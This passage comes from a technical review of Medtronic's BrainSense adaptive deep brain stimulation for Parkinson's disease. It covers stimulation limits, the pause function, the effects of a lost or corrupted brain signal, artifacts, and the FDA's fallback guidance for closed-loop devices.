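Some of the average widths differ slightly from the gap between the average limits, probably because of rounding and missing data. The widths varied a lot between leads. In dual-threshold mode, the standard deviation was 0.6 mA, so widths of 0.3 mA and 1.5 mA were both within one standard deviation of the average. For some patients, aDBS was therefore quite close to fixed stimulation.

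The average width in dual-threshold mode was about 3.5% of the programmable range. The top of that range is far beyond the doses in the trial. With everything else constant, 25.5 mA would deliver about 72 times as much energy as 3.0 mA. Medtronic warns in its *BrainSense™ Adaptive DBS (aDBS) ADAPT-PD clinical trial overview* that high amplitudes combined with wide pulses could damage brain tissue. The programmable range is too wide to protect a patient by itself, so protection depends much more on the limits the clinician enters.

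### A worked example

Suppose a patient in dual-threshold mode has limits of 2.1 and 3.0 mA and the default ramp times of 2.5 minutes up and 5 minutes down. To calculate how fast the current changes, it is necessary to know what distance those times cover. According to Medtronic's *Scientific compendium*, single-threshold mode moves between the lower and upper limits within 250 milliseconds, so its ramp time covers the full range. The company is less explicit about dual-threshold mode, but the ramp times most likely work the same way. The rates are then:

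- Up: (3.0 − 2.1) / 2.5 = 0.36 mA per minute
- Down: (3.0 − 2.1) / 5 = 0.18 mA per minute

The energy depends on the square of the amplitude, so the ratio between the two limits is

(3.0 / 2.1)² ≈ 2.04.

A 43% increase in current therefore doubles the energy. If a dose of levodopa wears off and the beta reading stays high, stimulation takes two and a half minutes to rise from the lowest permitted level to one with twice the energy. After the next pill takes effect, stimulation takes at least five minutes to return to the lowest level.

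The limits also affect how fast the current changes. If the clinician doubles the range to 1.8 mA and leaves the ramp times alone, the current changes twice as fast, rising at 0.72 mA a minute. With limits as far apart as those on the Tokyo patient's left side, the default ramp would raise the current by 1.12 mA a minute. A clinician who wants a wider range without faster changes has to lengthen the ramp times.

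### What narrow limits prevent

Narrow limits reduce the harm a bad decision by the algorithm can do. On the Berlin averages, an algorithm that was wrong all day could deliver at most about 12% more current than the patient's old fixed setting, or 16% less. Because the patient had already lived with a current in that range, the result would probably be uncomfortable rather than dangerous.

The same limits also restrict the algorithm when it is right. The Tokyo patient's fixed setting was 2.2 mA, and his average current on aDBS outside the hospital was 2.93 mA. If his doctors had set limits as close to his fixed setting as the Berlin team did, the current could not have gone much above 2.4 mA. The higher average doesn't prove that he needed more current or that the wider range was better for him. But with narrow limits, his doctors could not have seen how he did on the higher current.

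None of these studies compared narrow and wide limits in the same patients, so there is little evidence on which width works best. A cautious approach would be to start with a narrow range and widen it if the patient still has symptoms when the current is at a limit.

### When the limits themselves are wrong

An algorithm can follow its rule, stay within its limits and still give a patient the wrong amount of current. In four of the eight Berlin patients, the lower limit that the team had chosen while the patient was on medication proved too low. Each time, the beta thresholds were not yet tracking the patient's condition properly, so the current could be at its lower limit after levodopa had worn off, when an amplitude that had been enough with the drug was too weak.

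The same weakness may show up during sleep, because the algorithm reduces the current at night, when the patient may not have taken levodopa for hours. After the first setup, Busch and colleagues had to correct problems including painful muscle contractions at night and long "off" periods in the morning. They don't say how many of these problems the lower limit caused, but testing the limit only after a daytime dose gives little assurance that it is high enough at night.

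The limits can also be wrong even when the thresholds are set correctly. In one Berlin patient, the current on the left side moved between 2.2 and 2.7 mA as intended, but tremor kept returning at the lower limit, especially before the next dose of medication. The team raised the lower limit to 2.4 mA, which cut the algorithm's range from 0.5 to 0.3 mA if the upper limit stayed the same.

An upper limit can be too high. An amplitude that suits a patient without medication may cause dyskinesia when levodopa is also active. The current should normally be low by then, but dyskinetic movements can disturb the signal in a way that looks like high beta power. The algorithm then raises the current, which can worsen the dyskinesia. The Berlin team lowered the upper limit as part of the solution for one patient with this problem.

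Busch and colleagues recommend that when the stimulation current does not match the patient's condition, clinicians also test the limits in the opposite medication state. The clinician checks that the lower limit provides enough stimulation off medication and that the upper limit is tolerable on medication. Once the algorithm is tracking the patient well, the limits can gradually return to their original values. The precaution is sensible, but it narrows the stimulation range while the team is still learning how the patient responds.

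Their advice also helps clinicians decide which setting to change. If the current stays at one limit most of the time, the thresholds are probably wrong. If the current moves as it should but symptoms persist, the clinician should check whether they occur when the current is low or high and adjust the corresponding limit.

In ADAPT-PD's dual-threshold mode, a mistake in a limit could also make the thresholds wrong, because clinicians measured them with the current at each limit. If the lower limit was too low, it would suppress beta less, and the upper LFP threshold would be too high. The patient would then get too little current, and the algorithm would wait too long before adding more. An upper limit that was too high would have the opposite effect, because beta power would have to fall further before the algorithm reduced the current. Thresholds taken from home recordings, as in Berlin,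 don't depend on the limits in this way.

The trial's adverse events suggest that clinicians needed time to get the settings right. During setup and adjustment, 16 of 70 participants had dyskinesia related to stimulation, and 13 had a worsening of their Parkinson's symptoms. In the evaluation phase that followed, two of 60 had such dyskinesia and eight had worsening symptoms. Better limits may explain part of the improvement, but clinicians were also adjusting thresholds and ramp times, and some participants who did badly on aDBS had left the trial.

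Medtronic has since simplified the procedure for commercial use. It tells clinicians that setting up aDBS needs no off-medication visit beyond the standard one when DBS is first programmed, which spares patients an unpleasant day without levodopa. But the Berlin team found that limits chosen on medication could be too low, and for someone who has had DBS for years, the results of that first visit may be badly out of date.

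## Fixed stimulation as the starting point and the pause setting

The clinician's limits on the current apply only while adaptation is running. The implant delivers a fixed amplitude, regardless of the brain signal, before a clinician turns aDBS on and whenever the patient pauses it.

### Why fixed stimulation comes first

Medtronic shipped the adaptive feature disabled in both the implant and the patient's app. According to the FDA, the app shows its adaptive screens only when it connects to an implant with aDBS enabled. Patients who already have a compatible handset don't need a new one, but they won't see a pause button until a clinician turns the feature on.

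The FDA accepted earlier studies of fixed stimulation (cDBS) as support for the updated system, so Medtronic needed new clinical data only on the adaptive option. ADAPT-PD enrolled people who already responded to DBS and were on stable stimulation settings and medication. They kept their existing settings for about 30 more days before clinicians set up aDBS. After the adjustment period, participants could continue with an adaptive mode only if it worked at least as well as cDBS.

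Fixed stimulation can also continue alongside aDBS, because in single-threshold mode a side without a usable signal stays on cDBS. In the trial, clinicians assigned 48 participants, with 96 leads, to single-threshold mode, but the FDA's data on adaptive settings cover only 72 of these leads. In dual-threshold mode, where one signal can control both sides, the data cover 103 of 110 leads. Incomplete records may explain some of the 24 single-threshold leads absent from the data, but many were probably on sides left on cDBS.

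### How long patients wait before starting aDBS

Clinicians usually start cDBS within weeks of surgery. In a survey of 50 clinicians (*Real-world deep brain stimulation programming practices for Parkinson's disease in India*), half said they most often started it one to two weeks after implanting the neurostimulator, and another 28% said three to four weeks.

Finding a good fixed setting takes longer. *Stimulation settings in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation for parkinson’s disease* describes the routine at one hospital, where clinicians turned on stimulation five to seven days after surgery. A rehabilitation center then adjusted the amplitude and medication over several weeks. At three months, the hospital tested the contacts again with the patient off medication, and made further changes at six and twelve months.

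*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) recommends waiting at least a month after surgery before starting aDBS. The operation can temporarily suppress beta activity, so thresholds set during that time could be wrong once the signal recovers. It also recommends that cDBS remain the default for any patient without a reliable signal. However, a month is the minimum for the signal to settle, and on the hospital's schedule the fixed setting would still be changing at that point.

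The patients in the main studies waited much longer. In ADAPT-PD, participants had received their current neurostimulator an average of six months before enrolling. Their leads had been in place for an average of 2.9 years, ranging from about ten weeks to 11 years. The average is high mainly because almost a quarter of participants had a replacement neurostimulator, often connected to much older leads. The eight patients in Berlin had been on DBS for one to four years and then spent about two more weeks on cDBS while the implant recorded their brain signals.

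These waits don't show how long a new patient needs to stay on cDBS. The Berlin patients received their implants before aDBS was on sale in Europe. Busch and colleagues think their method might also work for people new to DBS, but acknowledge that it benefited from fixed settings clinicians had already optimized. The usual wait in ordinary clinics is still unclear.

A satisfactory fixed setting is worth finding first, even if the signal is ready sooner, because it gives the clinician a baseline to compare aDBS with and the patient a tested setting to return to.

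### What happens when a patient pauses aDBS

To pause adaptation, the patient needs the handset and a communicator, a small device that relays commands between the handset and the implant. Both must be charged and switched on. Medtronic's *DBS therapy patient programmer Model TH91 for Percept™ neurostimulators Quick guide* (2023) tells patients to keep the communicator within a meter of the implant, open the app and tap "Connect".

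When the patient presses "Pause adaptive therapy", the implant switches to the fixed level set by the clinician. To restart adaptation, the patient presses "Resume adaptive therapy". Medtronic's patient handbook mentions no timer that restarts adaptation, so a patient who forgets to press the button probably stays on fixed stimulation.

Turning therapy off is a separate command that takes more effort. The patient confirms the choice and may also need to hold the communicator directly over the implant.

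| What the patient does | What the implant delivers | How the earlier treatment returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses adaptive therapy | Fixed stimulation programmed by the clinician | The patient presses "Resume adaptive therapy" |
| Turns therapy off | No stimulation | The patient turns therapy on, which restores the previous group of settings |
| Activates MRI mode | A group of settings suitable for the scan, or no stimulation | The patient exits MRI mode, which restores the previous group of settings |

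The FDA counted the pause among the measures that reduce the risks of aDBS, and said patients would always be able to use it. But they can't pause aDBS while the handset's battery is flat. Someone also has to notice that the treatment isn't working well and operate the app, which may be hard for a person with severe tremor or slowness. The general rules for Medtronic's DBS system partly address this by excluding patients who can't operate the controls and have nobody to help them.

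### Pausing can raise or lower the current

Because the pause level is fixed, its immediate effect depends on what the algorithm was doing at the time. Take the Berlin averages, with limits of 1.71 and 2.28 mA, and suppose the clinician uses the old fixed amplitude of 2.04 mA as the pause level:

- If the current is at the lower limit, pausing raises it by 19% and the energy by 42%.
- If the current is at the upper limit, pausing lowers it by 11% and the energy by 20%.

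This matters most for a patient with dyskinesia. If the algorithm has raised the current because of movement artifacts, pausing should help. If the current is already at its lower limit and the dyskinesia comes from a strong dose of levodopa, pausing raises the current and could make the movements worse. The patient may not be able to tell these situations apart, so the clinician should explain that pausing does not always reduce stimulation.

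### MRI mode and the battery

Before an MRI scan, the patient or clinician has to put the implant into MRI mode, because pausing stimulation is not enough. The app first asks whether the patient has a report confirming the system is eligible for the scan. If there is no report, the app can run a test, which may be briefly uncomfortable because it uses different settings from the patient's normal treatment.

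The app always offers "Therapy off" for an MRI scan, but it offers stimulation only if the clinician has prepared a compatible group of settings. A patient with a good pause level may therefore still have to go without stimulation during the scan. The clinician may also activate MRI mode before the appointment, which makes the interruption longer than the scan.

When the patient exits MRI mode after the scan, the implant returns to its previous group. If that group was adaptive, adaptation should resume, but it is worth checking this in the app.

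The patient handbook lists adaptive therapy as unavailable only in MRI mode. The handbook is for the Percept PC, which is not rechargeable, so it does not cover whether charging the newer Percept RC interrupts adaptation. According to the handbook, when the Percept PC's battery reaches the end of its service life, the implant stops all therapy, so fixed stimulation is not available as a backup. Before then, an alert prompts the patient to contact the clinic about a replacement.

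### How often adaptation stopped in the trial

During the evaluation phase of ADAPT-PD, adaptation ran for an average of 97.2% of the time in single-threshold mode and 98.6% in dual-threshold mode. Over a 30-day period, that is about 20 hours without adaptation in single-threshold mode and 10 hours in dual-threshold mode.

Patients probably differed widely around these averages. In single-threshold mode, the standard deviation was 14 percentage points. Because no lead can run for more than 100% of the time, this suggests that most ran almost constantly while a few had long interruptions. For example, if 68 of the 72 leads had run all the time and the other four half the time, the average would still have been 97.2%.

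The figures also don't show why adaptation was not running. Patients may have paused it, but the FDA's list of departures from the trial protocol also includes one switch to cDBS at night and one case of aDBS being off during the evaluation phase. Staff also mistakenly reprogrammed one participant to cDBS for the whole phase. The percentages don't separate such cases from pauses, MRI scans or any automatic suspension. Adaptation could also be running without the current changing.

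Stanslaski and colleagues report that participants in the trial could pause aDBS whenever they felt it was not working well, returning to their earlier cDBS settings. They were then supposed to tell the clinician, who adjusted the treatment and recorded any adverse event. The FDA counted 74 visits for stimulation-related adverse events that involved a temporary pause or suspension.

| Trial phase | Visits for stimulation-related adverse events | Visits involving a pause | Participants who paused |
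|---|---|---|---|
| Enrollment and cDBS baseline | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| aDBS setup and adjustment | 77 | 48 | 25 |
| aDBS evaluation | 33 | 10 | 7 |
| Long-term follow-up | 38 | 10 | 9 |
| Extended access | 33 | 5 | 4 |

The FDA's 65% figure for the setup phase is that phase's share of the 74 visits, not the share of participants who paused. In that phase, 25 of the 70 participants (about 36%) paused. Pauses were also a common response to side effects during setup, occurring in 62% of the relevant visits, compared with 15% during extended access.

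According to the FDA, the number of pauses fell after setup and then remained consistent. The count was ten visits in both the evaluation phase and long-term follow-up, but evaluation lasted about two months and follow-up about ten months, so pauses became much less frequent. Better settings and the departure of people who did badly on aDBS may both have contributed, as they may have to the fall in side effects after setup.

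The table can't show how often patients paused at home without reporting an adverse event, or how long the pauses lasted. It also includes one pause from before aDBS setup, when participants should have had nothing to pause. That entry may be an error, or the FDA may have grouped visits by when the side effect began.

There is also little evidence on how well pausing worked. The FDA reports that 127 stimulation-related events resolved after reprogramming, a change of mode or a temporary pause, but it does not separate the three. A pause might have relieved the symptoms, or it might only have kept the patient comfortable until a clinician corrected the adaptive settings. People in the trial used the pause, especially early on, but the trial did not test it as a treatment.

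### When the fixed level is out of date

Conditions in ADAPT-PD were favorable for the pause. Participants had recently spent a month on the fixed settings they would return to, and clinicians expected their medication to stay the same until the end of the evaluation phase. By contrast, someone who has used aDBS successfully for three years may have a pause level that nobody has tested since they started.

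Medication is the most obvious thing that can change. Among the visits for stimulation-related adverse events, the FDA recorded two medication changes during setup, one during evaluation, two during long-term follow-up and seven during extended access. These numbers are small and cover only changes connected with side effects, but most of the changes came late in the trial, when the original fixed settings were oldest.

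*Adaptive vs. Conventional Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a more extreme case, a patient followed for a year on aDBS with short intervals of cDBS. After nine months, the patient stopped all dopaminergic drugs and stayed on aDBS. A fixed amplitude chosen to work alongside those drugs could easily be too weak without them. If a doctor instead increases the medication, the old amplitude may cause dyskinesia.

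Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend checking the LFP thresholds periodically because beta activity changes with medication, disease progression and long-term stimulation. The patient's need for current can change too, so the pause level deserves the same checks. An outdated pause level is easier to overlook than a wrong threshold, which may cause symptoms every day and may show up in the implant's recordings as current stuck at a limit. The outdated pause level causes no trouble until the patient uses it, probably when something else has already gone wrong.

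If pausing adaptive stimulation had returned the Tokyo patient to his old fixed setting, the current would have dropped 25% from his average outside the hospital, and the energy would have dropped 44%. He might have managed well on the lower current, as he had before, but the change would have been large and sudden.

Changes to the stimulation can cause the same problem. In seven of the 16 hemispheres in Berlin, the team had to adjust the cDBS settings before starting aDBS because the existing contacts or type of stimulation did not allow sensing. Patients could return to their old program at home if they got worse. If the later pause level used the new contacts, the patient would have used that setting for only about two weeks, despite having had DBS for years.

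Clinicians can guard against this by testing the pause level whenever they make a major change to the medication, contacts, pulse rate or stimulation limits. A brief clinic check would catch a level that is clearly too strong. A few days on fixed stimulation at home would be more informative, because it would cover several medication cycles. One Berlin patient spent two days with aDBS paused, so a test of this length is feasible.

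Such tests take time, and the Berlin patients already needed four to 13 programming visits each. For someone with narrow stimulation limits and stable medication, an old pause level is unlikely to be far wrong, and it is usually safer than no stimulation. Patients with wide limits or recent medication changes have more to gain from regular checks.

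## What happens when the brain signal is lost or corrupted

A patient can pause aDBS only after someone notices a problem. If the brain signal fails while the patient is asleep, or if symptoms return slowly, the implant may run on a bad signal for hours or days. An implant could guard against this by detecting the failure and returning to fixed stimulation automatically, but the public documents on BrainSense aDBS do not establish that it does this.

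### Whether the implant returns to fixed stimulation by itself

The FDA says the implant reverts to a fixed level of stimulation when the patient pauses adaptation, but does not describe an automatic return to that level when sensing fails. Stanslaski and colleagues describe each part of the control loop and say that movement and heartbeat artifacts can cause wrong adjustments. Their remedies are averaging, onset timers and slow ramps, all of which leave the algorithm in control of stimulation.

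Medtronic's patient handbook shows four alerts that can appear in the app: the communicator's battery is low, the communicator is out of reach, the neurostimulator's battery is running out, and the neurostimulator's battery has run out. None of them is for a lost brain signal, so a patient's first warning might be the return of symptoms.

The patient's account in Tomorrow Edition is also evidence against an automatic return to a fixed level, at least for weak signals. If the implant made that switch whenever the signal was too weak, his stimulation should not have repeatedly dropped to the lower limit. But this is one person's account, and the implant might treat a missing signal differently from a weak one.

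An automatic fallback could still exist. In its summary, the FDA classes aDBS as "essential performance" and acknowledges that the system's behavior during adaptation could put patients at risk. Medtronic therefore had to assess what would happen if electromagnetic interference stopped the implant from detecting the LFP properly. The FDA reports that testing showed the risks were "adequately mitigated", but it does not say how. The mitigation could be an automatic switch to cDBS or the filters and stimulation limits that Stanslaski and colleagues describe. Until Medtronic confirms that an automatic switch exists, clinicians should not tell patients to rely on one.

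### Patients with no usable signal

Some patients have no usable signal to begin with. ADAPT-PD staff tested for this before anyone started aDBS. They turned stimulation off for about 15 minutes, then recorded from three pairs of contacts on each lead. To continue, a participant needed a peak of at least 1.2 microvolts between 8 and 30 Hz on at least one side of the brain.

Of the 85 people who enrolled, 72 passed, 12 failed, and one had no result. Six of the 12 who failed had signal artifact. Stanslaski and colleagues report that 11 of the 68 participants in the main group had no qualifying peak. Artifact was the most common reason, affecting six people. Four others had a peak that was too weak or outside the frequency range, and one left before staff recorded any signal.

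The FDA describes two further failures during setup, which would bring the total to 14, but its table of withdrawals lists only 12 (ten before the end of the cDBS baseline and two during setup). Two people who failed the screening may have been recorded as leaving for another reason. Depending on the count, between 14% and 16% of participants could not use aDBS because of their signal or because clinicians could not set it up.

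The share of patients without a qualifying peak could be higher in ordinary clinics, because some of the trial's doctors had checked for a peak before enrolling patients. The share also varied with lead location. All 17 participants with leads in the internal globus pallidus had a qualifying peak, compared with 40 of the 51 with leads in the subthalamic nucleus.

Whether a peak is found also depends on how it is identified. When participants were on medication, clinicians found a peak in 56 of 66 (85%). An automated analysis of recordings from 63 of the 66 found one in 45 (71%), so some of the peaks clinicians accepted were probably faint or unclear.

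Medtronic designed its newer SenSight leads for sensing, and Stanslaski and colleagues expect them to pick up less noise from the heart. All 17 people in the trial's second group had these leads, and none left the trial before the baseline phase ended. In the main group, where most people had older leads, ten of 68 left during that phase because they failed LFP screening. At the same failure rate, a group of 17 would have no failures about 7% of the time, so the difference is encouraging but not conclusive.

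A failed screening does little harm, because the patient stays on cDBS. A signal that fails after aDBS has started is more of a concern, because the algorithm is already using it. From the evaluation phase onwards, no participant left ADAPT-PD because of a lost signal. That is reassuring, but these participants had already passed the screening, and a count of withdrawals would not include a signal that disappeared for a few days and then came back.

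### Signals that change after setup

The controller follows a band only 5 Hz wide, so a patient's peak can move out of it. Medtronic's *Scientific compendium BrainSense™ Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* acknowledges that recordings from a narrow band could miss a shift in frequency or a new rhythm. If the Tokyo patient's peak moved from 16.6 to 21 Hz, for example, it would be outside his band, and the reading would fall even if the rhythm stayed as strong.

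Data from ADAPT-PD tentatively suggest that the most prominent peak can change with medication. Off medication, 31% of the peaks that clinicians chose were in the alpha band, compared with 21% on medication. But the two sets of recordings did not come from exactly the same people, so levodopa may not explain all of the difference.

The wiring can also fail. In *Concurrent stimulation and sensing in bi-directional brain interfaces*, Ansó, Benjaber and colleagues (2022) reported 89 impedance measurements from 14 patients with the Summit RC+S research implant. Eight were abnormally high, at around 50,000 ohms, because two patients each had a faulty connection on one side between the lead and the neurostimulator. The team solved the problem in later patients by adding medical adhesive to the connector.

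A recording can change even when the brain and the wiring have not. Swinnen (2025), describing the experience of a group of BrainSense users, reports that the signal with stimulation off differs from the signal with stimulation on at 0.0 mA. The patient receives no current at either setting, but the stimulation circuits are active at the second. In ADAPT-PD, staff screened participants with stimulation off, whereas the algorithm has to work with it on, so a clean recording at screening does not guarantee a clean one during treatment.

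Swinnen also reports problems with the neurostimulator's internal clock. These probably affect the interpretation of recordings more than the control of stimulation. If the recorded times are wrong, a clinician might link a change in the signal to the wrong dose of levodopa and then adjust a threshold that was already correct.

### Heartbeat and movement

According to Ansó and colleagues, the signals that the implant measures from deep brain structures are between 1 and 20 microvolts, while artifacts can reach thousands of microvolts. The implant removes most of this interference by measuring the difference between the two contacts on either side of the stimulating contact, which cancels anything that reaches both equally.

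Interference cancels completely only when the two contacts match. Ansó and colleagues found that the impedances of paired contacts typically differed by 15% to 20%. If a 1 millivolt disturbance reaches both contacts and 1% of it remains after the subtraction, that leaves 10 microvolts, about five times the average peak of 1.96 microvolts in ADAPT-PD.

The heartbeat is a persistent source of such interference because the neurostimulator is usually in the chest. Medtronic notes that the heart's electrical signal overlaps the beta band, so the implant can't remove it by filtering out other frequencies. The company suggests placing the neurostimulator on the right side of the chest, farther from the heart, and using leads designed for sensing. Surgeons have to make both choices before anyone sets up aDBS.

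The type of pulse also affects how much of the heartbeat appears in the recorded brain signal. After each pulse, the device has to recover the charge it delivered. Active recharge does this with a matching pulse in the opposite direction, while passive recharge lets the charge drain away more slowly. In two people with essential tremor, Ansó and colleagues saw a clear heartbeat artifact with passive recharge, even with the current at 0 mA. Active recharge reduced it considerably.

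Active recharge uses more power, so it best suits rechargeable devices. Ansó and colleagues say that non-rechargeable neurostimulators, including the Percept PC, often offer only passive recharge. ADAPT-PD used the Percept PC, which may help explain why artifact was such a common reason for failing screening.

Movement is harder to deal with because it comes and goes. *Artifact Characterization and a Multipurpose Template-Based Offline Removal Solution* identifies three sources of artifact in Percept recordings from seven people and discusses how they might affect aDBS. Its solution cleans up recordings afterwards, so it can help researchers but can't protect a patient whose implant has to respond immediately. In 2025, Busch and colleagues in Berlin saw the clinical consequences when walking and dyskinesia disturbed the signal in some of their patients.

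In ADAPT-PD, software on the clinician's tablet checked for movement and heartbeat artifacts before aDBS began. If it flagged a recording, the clinician could still choose a peak from the spectrum by eye. Stanslaski and colleagues also describe a more demanding test, in which the clinician changes the current while watching the LFP. A real beta rhythm should weaken as stimulation rises, but interference from the heart should not.

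These checks are good, but they happen at setup. A patient whose signal is clean while sitting still in the clinic may have a very different one while climbing stairs at home. The safeguards that operate after setup work best against brief disturbances.

### Interference from stimulation itself

A change in the current creates its own artifact. In the worst case, the algorithm responds to that artifact by changing the current again, which creates another artifact, and the current keeps rising and falling regardless of the patient's condition.

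This loop occurred in all three people with Parkinson's disease in whom Ansó and colleagues tested a fast algorithm on the Summit RC+S. The current rose from zero to the patient's usual level in 200 to 300 milliseconds. Each rise caused a disturbance of more than 50 microvolts, over ten times the size of the brain rhythm, and the device counted it as a burst of beta activity. Ignoring the signal for at least 700 milliseconds after each change stopped the loop, but the device then responded too late to the next real burst.

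The researchers reproduced the disturbance in a bench test with a different implant, the DyNeuMo-2. Switching a 3 mA current on or off disrupted the recording for 700 to 1,000 milliseconds. They attribute the problem mainly to how electrodes interact with tissue and to the sensing circuit's input filter, so it is unlikely to be specific to one manufacturer.

The researchers then changed several settings at once in a 72-year-old man. They used a faster-recovering filter, analyzed shorter stretches of signal and varied the current only between 2.0 and 2.6 mA. With a 250-millisecond ramp and a 550-millisecond blanking period, the loop disappeared, and the timing of stimulation varied in a way that suggested it was following his brain activity. The published example lasts ten seconds, so it shows that a fast algorithm can work on an implant but not how reliably it works over months.

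BrainSense aDBS uses the same ramp and blanking times by default in single-threshold mode. In ADAPT-PD, the limits in that mode were 0.8 mA apart on average, close to the 0.6 mA in the successful test. Smaller changes in current produce smaller artifacts, so a lower limit above zero reduces artifacts as well as preventing undertreatment.

Dual-threshold mode should be less vulnerable to brief disturbances in the recording. When Ansó and colleagues raised the current by 0.1 mA once per second, each step briefly increased power across many frequencies, but the recording recovered within half a second. The shortest onset time in the trial's dual-threshold mode, 1.2 seconds, would normally be long enough for the device to ignore such a disturbance. The approved software also allows an onset time of zero, which would remove that protection.

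The pulse rate also affects sensing. In ADAPT-PD, participants with SenSight leads had to use one of seven rates compatible with sensing, which included 125 Hz but not the common 130 Hz. One likely reason is aliasing, in which a signal appears at a lower frequency because the device samples it too slowly. At 250 samples a second, a 260 Hz wave produces the same readings as a 10 Hz wave. Stimulation at 130 Hz has a component at 260 Hz, so any part of it that got past the filters would appear in the alpha band. With 125 Hz stimulation, the equivalent component is at 250 Hz and would appear at 0 Hz, outside the range that controls aDBS.

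### Outside interference and a second neurostimulator

Electromagnetic interference from electrical equipment and other medical devices can also disturb the system. Medtronic warns patients that such interference may change the stimulation or damage the system. This warning covers DBS in general, but in aDBS, noise in the sensed signal can also lead the algorithm to change the current.

A second neurostimulator is a particularly difficult source of interference because it sends pulses into the same brain all day. Under the FDA-approved labeling, clinicians should therefore not use aDBS in anyone with more than one neurostimulator. ADAPT-PD excluded these patients, as well as people with pacemakers, defibrillators and spinal cord stimulators, so it provides no evidence on how well aDBS would work for them.

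One neurostimulator can serve two leads without the same problem, probably because it controls the timing of both sets of pulses. On the Summit RC+S, the sensing amplifier briefly blocks its input whenever the device sends a pulse. A separate neurostimulator runs on its own clock, so its pulses would arrive when the first device's input was not blocked. The artifact from another implant's stimulation is strong enough to be useful in research. Ansó and colleagues note that an implant can use it as a control signal on the opposite side of the brain.

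If both devices ran aDBS, each might make the other keep raising its current. If the first raised its current, the extra interference would increase the second's reading. The second would then raise its own current, and the first would pick up more interference. This could happen only if enough of the interference fell within the sensed band, and Medtronic has not reported it. The instruction not to use aDBS in these patients prevents the problem without relying on the software to detect it.

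### Three faults traced through the control rules

The effects of each kind of fault on stimulation described below are deduced from the published control rules, not observed in tests on the implant. They assume that the firmware has no additional safeguard that would intervene.

**A flat signal lowers the current to its lower limit.** The software accepts no threshold below 0.55 microvolts, so a reading of zero is below any threshold a clinician could enter. In single-threshold mode with the trial's settings, the current would reach its lower limit in less than a second. In dual-threshold mode, it would take about five minutes if it started at the upper limit. A peak that moved out of the measured band would have the same effect if the power left in the band was low enough.

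A lost signal produces a low reading, just as successful treatment does, so the algorithm might keep the current low when it should raise it. The patient might then feel well after a dose of levodopa but have symptoms as the dose wore off, which both patient and doctor could easily mistake for ordinary wearing off. Returning to the fixed level would give the patient more current if that level were above the lower limit.

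**A large, lasting artifact raises the current to its upper limit.** This can happen even if the reading is above the upper threshold only some of the time. Suppose the thresholds are 200 and 100, and the artifact adds 130 to every reading. Whenever the true value is above 70, the reading is above 200 and the current rises. When the true value is lower, the reading is between 130 and 200 and the current doesn't change. The current never falls, because the reading can't drop below 100.

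The same artifact would do much less harm if it had been present at setup, because the clinician's measurements would have included it. The thresholds would have been about 330 and 230, and the rule would still have followed changes in the brain signal. A steady artifact is therefore less dangerous than one that appears or grows later. Returning to the fixed level would reduce the current, which would probably relieve any dyskinesia caused by excess stimulation.

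**In dual-threshold mode, a signal stuck between the two thresholds freezes the current at its level when the fault began.** This could happen if the brain signal disappeared but moderate, steady noise remained. The stimulation would look like cDBS, but at a level nobody had chosen. If the fault began an hour after a pill, the patient could be left with a low current through the night. Single-threshold mode has no hold zone, so a constant reading would send the current to one of its limits instead.

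The size of the error depends on the limits. The table compares the energy delivered after each fault with the energy delivered at the patient's old fixed setting, using the average limits in Berlin and the much wider limits on the Tokyo patient's left side.

| Condition | Berlin averages | Limits like the Tokyo patient's |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | 2.04 mA, 100% of the energy | 2.2 mA, 100% of the energy |
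| Flat signal | 1.71 mA, 70% | 0.7 mA, 10% |
| Large, lasting artifact | 2.28 mA, 125% | 3.5 mA, 253% |
| Signal stuck between thresholds | Anywhere from 70% to 125% | Anywhere from 10% to 253% |

A patient could probably tolerate any of the three faults until the next appointment with the narrower limits, but with the wider ones a flat signal would cut the stimulation energy by nine-tenths and could bring back severe symptoms.

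One bad signal can also affect both sides of the body. If a shared signal like those in Berlin went flat, both currents would fall to their lower limits. In single-threshold mode, an artifact on one side would raise the current on both, even if the other side's signal were clean.

### How someone would notice a fault

The stimulation limits restrict the damage from a fault, but they don't detect it. A current of 1.71 mA is within the Berlin limits whether it results from a strong dose of levodopa or a broken wire. No published rule makes the implant stop adapting as long as the current stays within its limits.

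The best place to find a fault is the implant's own record, though someone has to check it. The ADAPT-PD clinicians could see the LFP and the stimulation current as ten-minute averages over up to 60 days, along with the share of each day the signal spent above, below or between the thresholds. A signal that had been below the lower threshold for a week would stand out, but short bursts of artifact would be harder to see in the averages.

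A current that is stuck at a limit can have more than one cause. When this happened in Berlin, the team moved the thresholds, but that won't help if the signal has been lost. Before moving the thresholds, the clinician should check that the LFP still responds when the current changes, as in the test at setup.

An automatic detector could also mistake a healthy low reading for a fault. A simple rule that switched to cDBS whenever the reading was low would often do so during normal sleep or after an effective dose of levodopa, and might raise the current just when the patient needed less. A better detector would have to check for more specific signs of a fault, such as a signal that never varies or doesn't respond to stimulation. This is feasible in principle, but the detector would need separate testing because a false alarm would also change the patient's treatment.

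## Fallback rules in device standards and other closed-loop implants

Detecting a fault helps only if the device has a safe fallback. Designers also have to decide whom the device should alert and how automatic control resumes. The FDA has published general advice on these questions. Makers of insulin pumps, pacemakers and nerve stimulators have answered them differently, largely because their devices cause different kinds of harm when they fail.

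### What counts as a fallback

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is guidance for manufacturers of devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust treatment in response. The agency issued it almost 17 months before approving BrainSense aDBS. The guidance defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it "stops operating due to detection of a fault". This definition comes from IEC 60601-1-10, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the controllers in such devices, first published in 2007.

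Under this definition, a device enters a fallback mode only if it detects a fault. If a flat brain signal sends the current to its lower limit, the device has not entered a fallback mode, because the controller is still running and has detected nothing wrong. The BrainSense pause doesn't fit the definition either, since the patient starts it and the implant need not detect a fault.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers design their devices to detect unsafe conditions in the patient or the equipment, such as an unexpected response to treatment, a drifting sensor, or a pump that delivers a different dose from the one the algorithm set. Its list of hazards includes both brief and lasting artifacts. The agency also asks manufacturers to consider how the algorithm responds to a poor or missing signal.

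The agency adds that some devices may need sensor monitoring so that they can switch to a backup sensor or a fallback mode. The agency gives no general figure for how bad a signal has to be before the device should switch. Manufacturers decide which recommendations are relevant to their device and justify the choice when they apply for approval.

The user should also get a warning before control fails completely. The FDA's example is a device that has been delivering treatment at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its target. In aDBS, the equivalent would be a current stuck at the upper limit while beta power stays above the upper threshold. The Berlin team learned of its stuck currents only at a follow-up visit.

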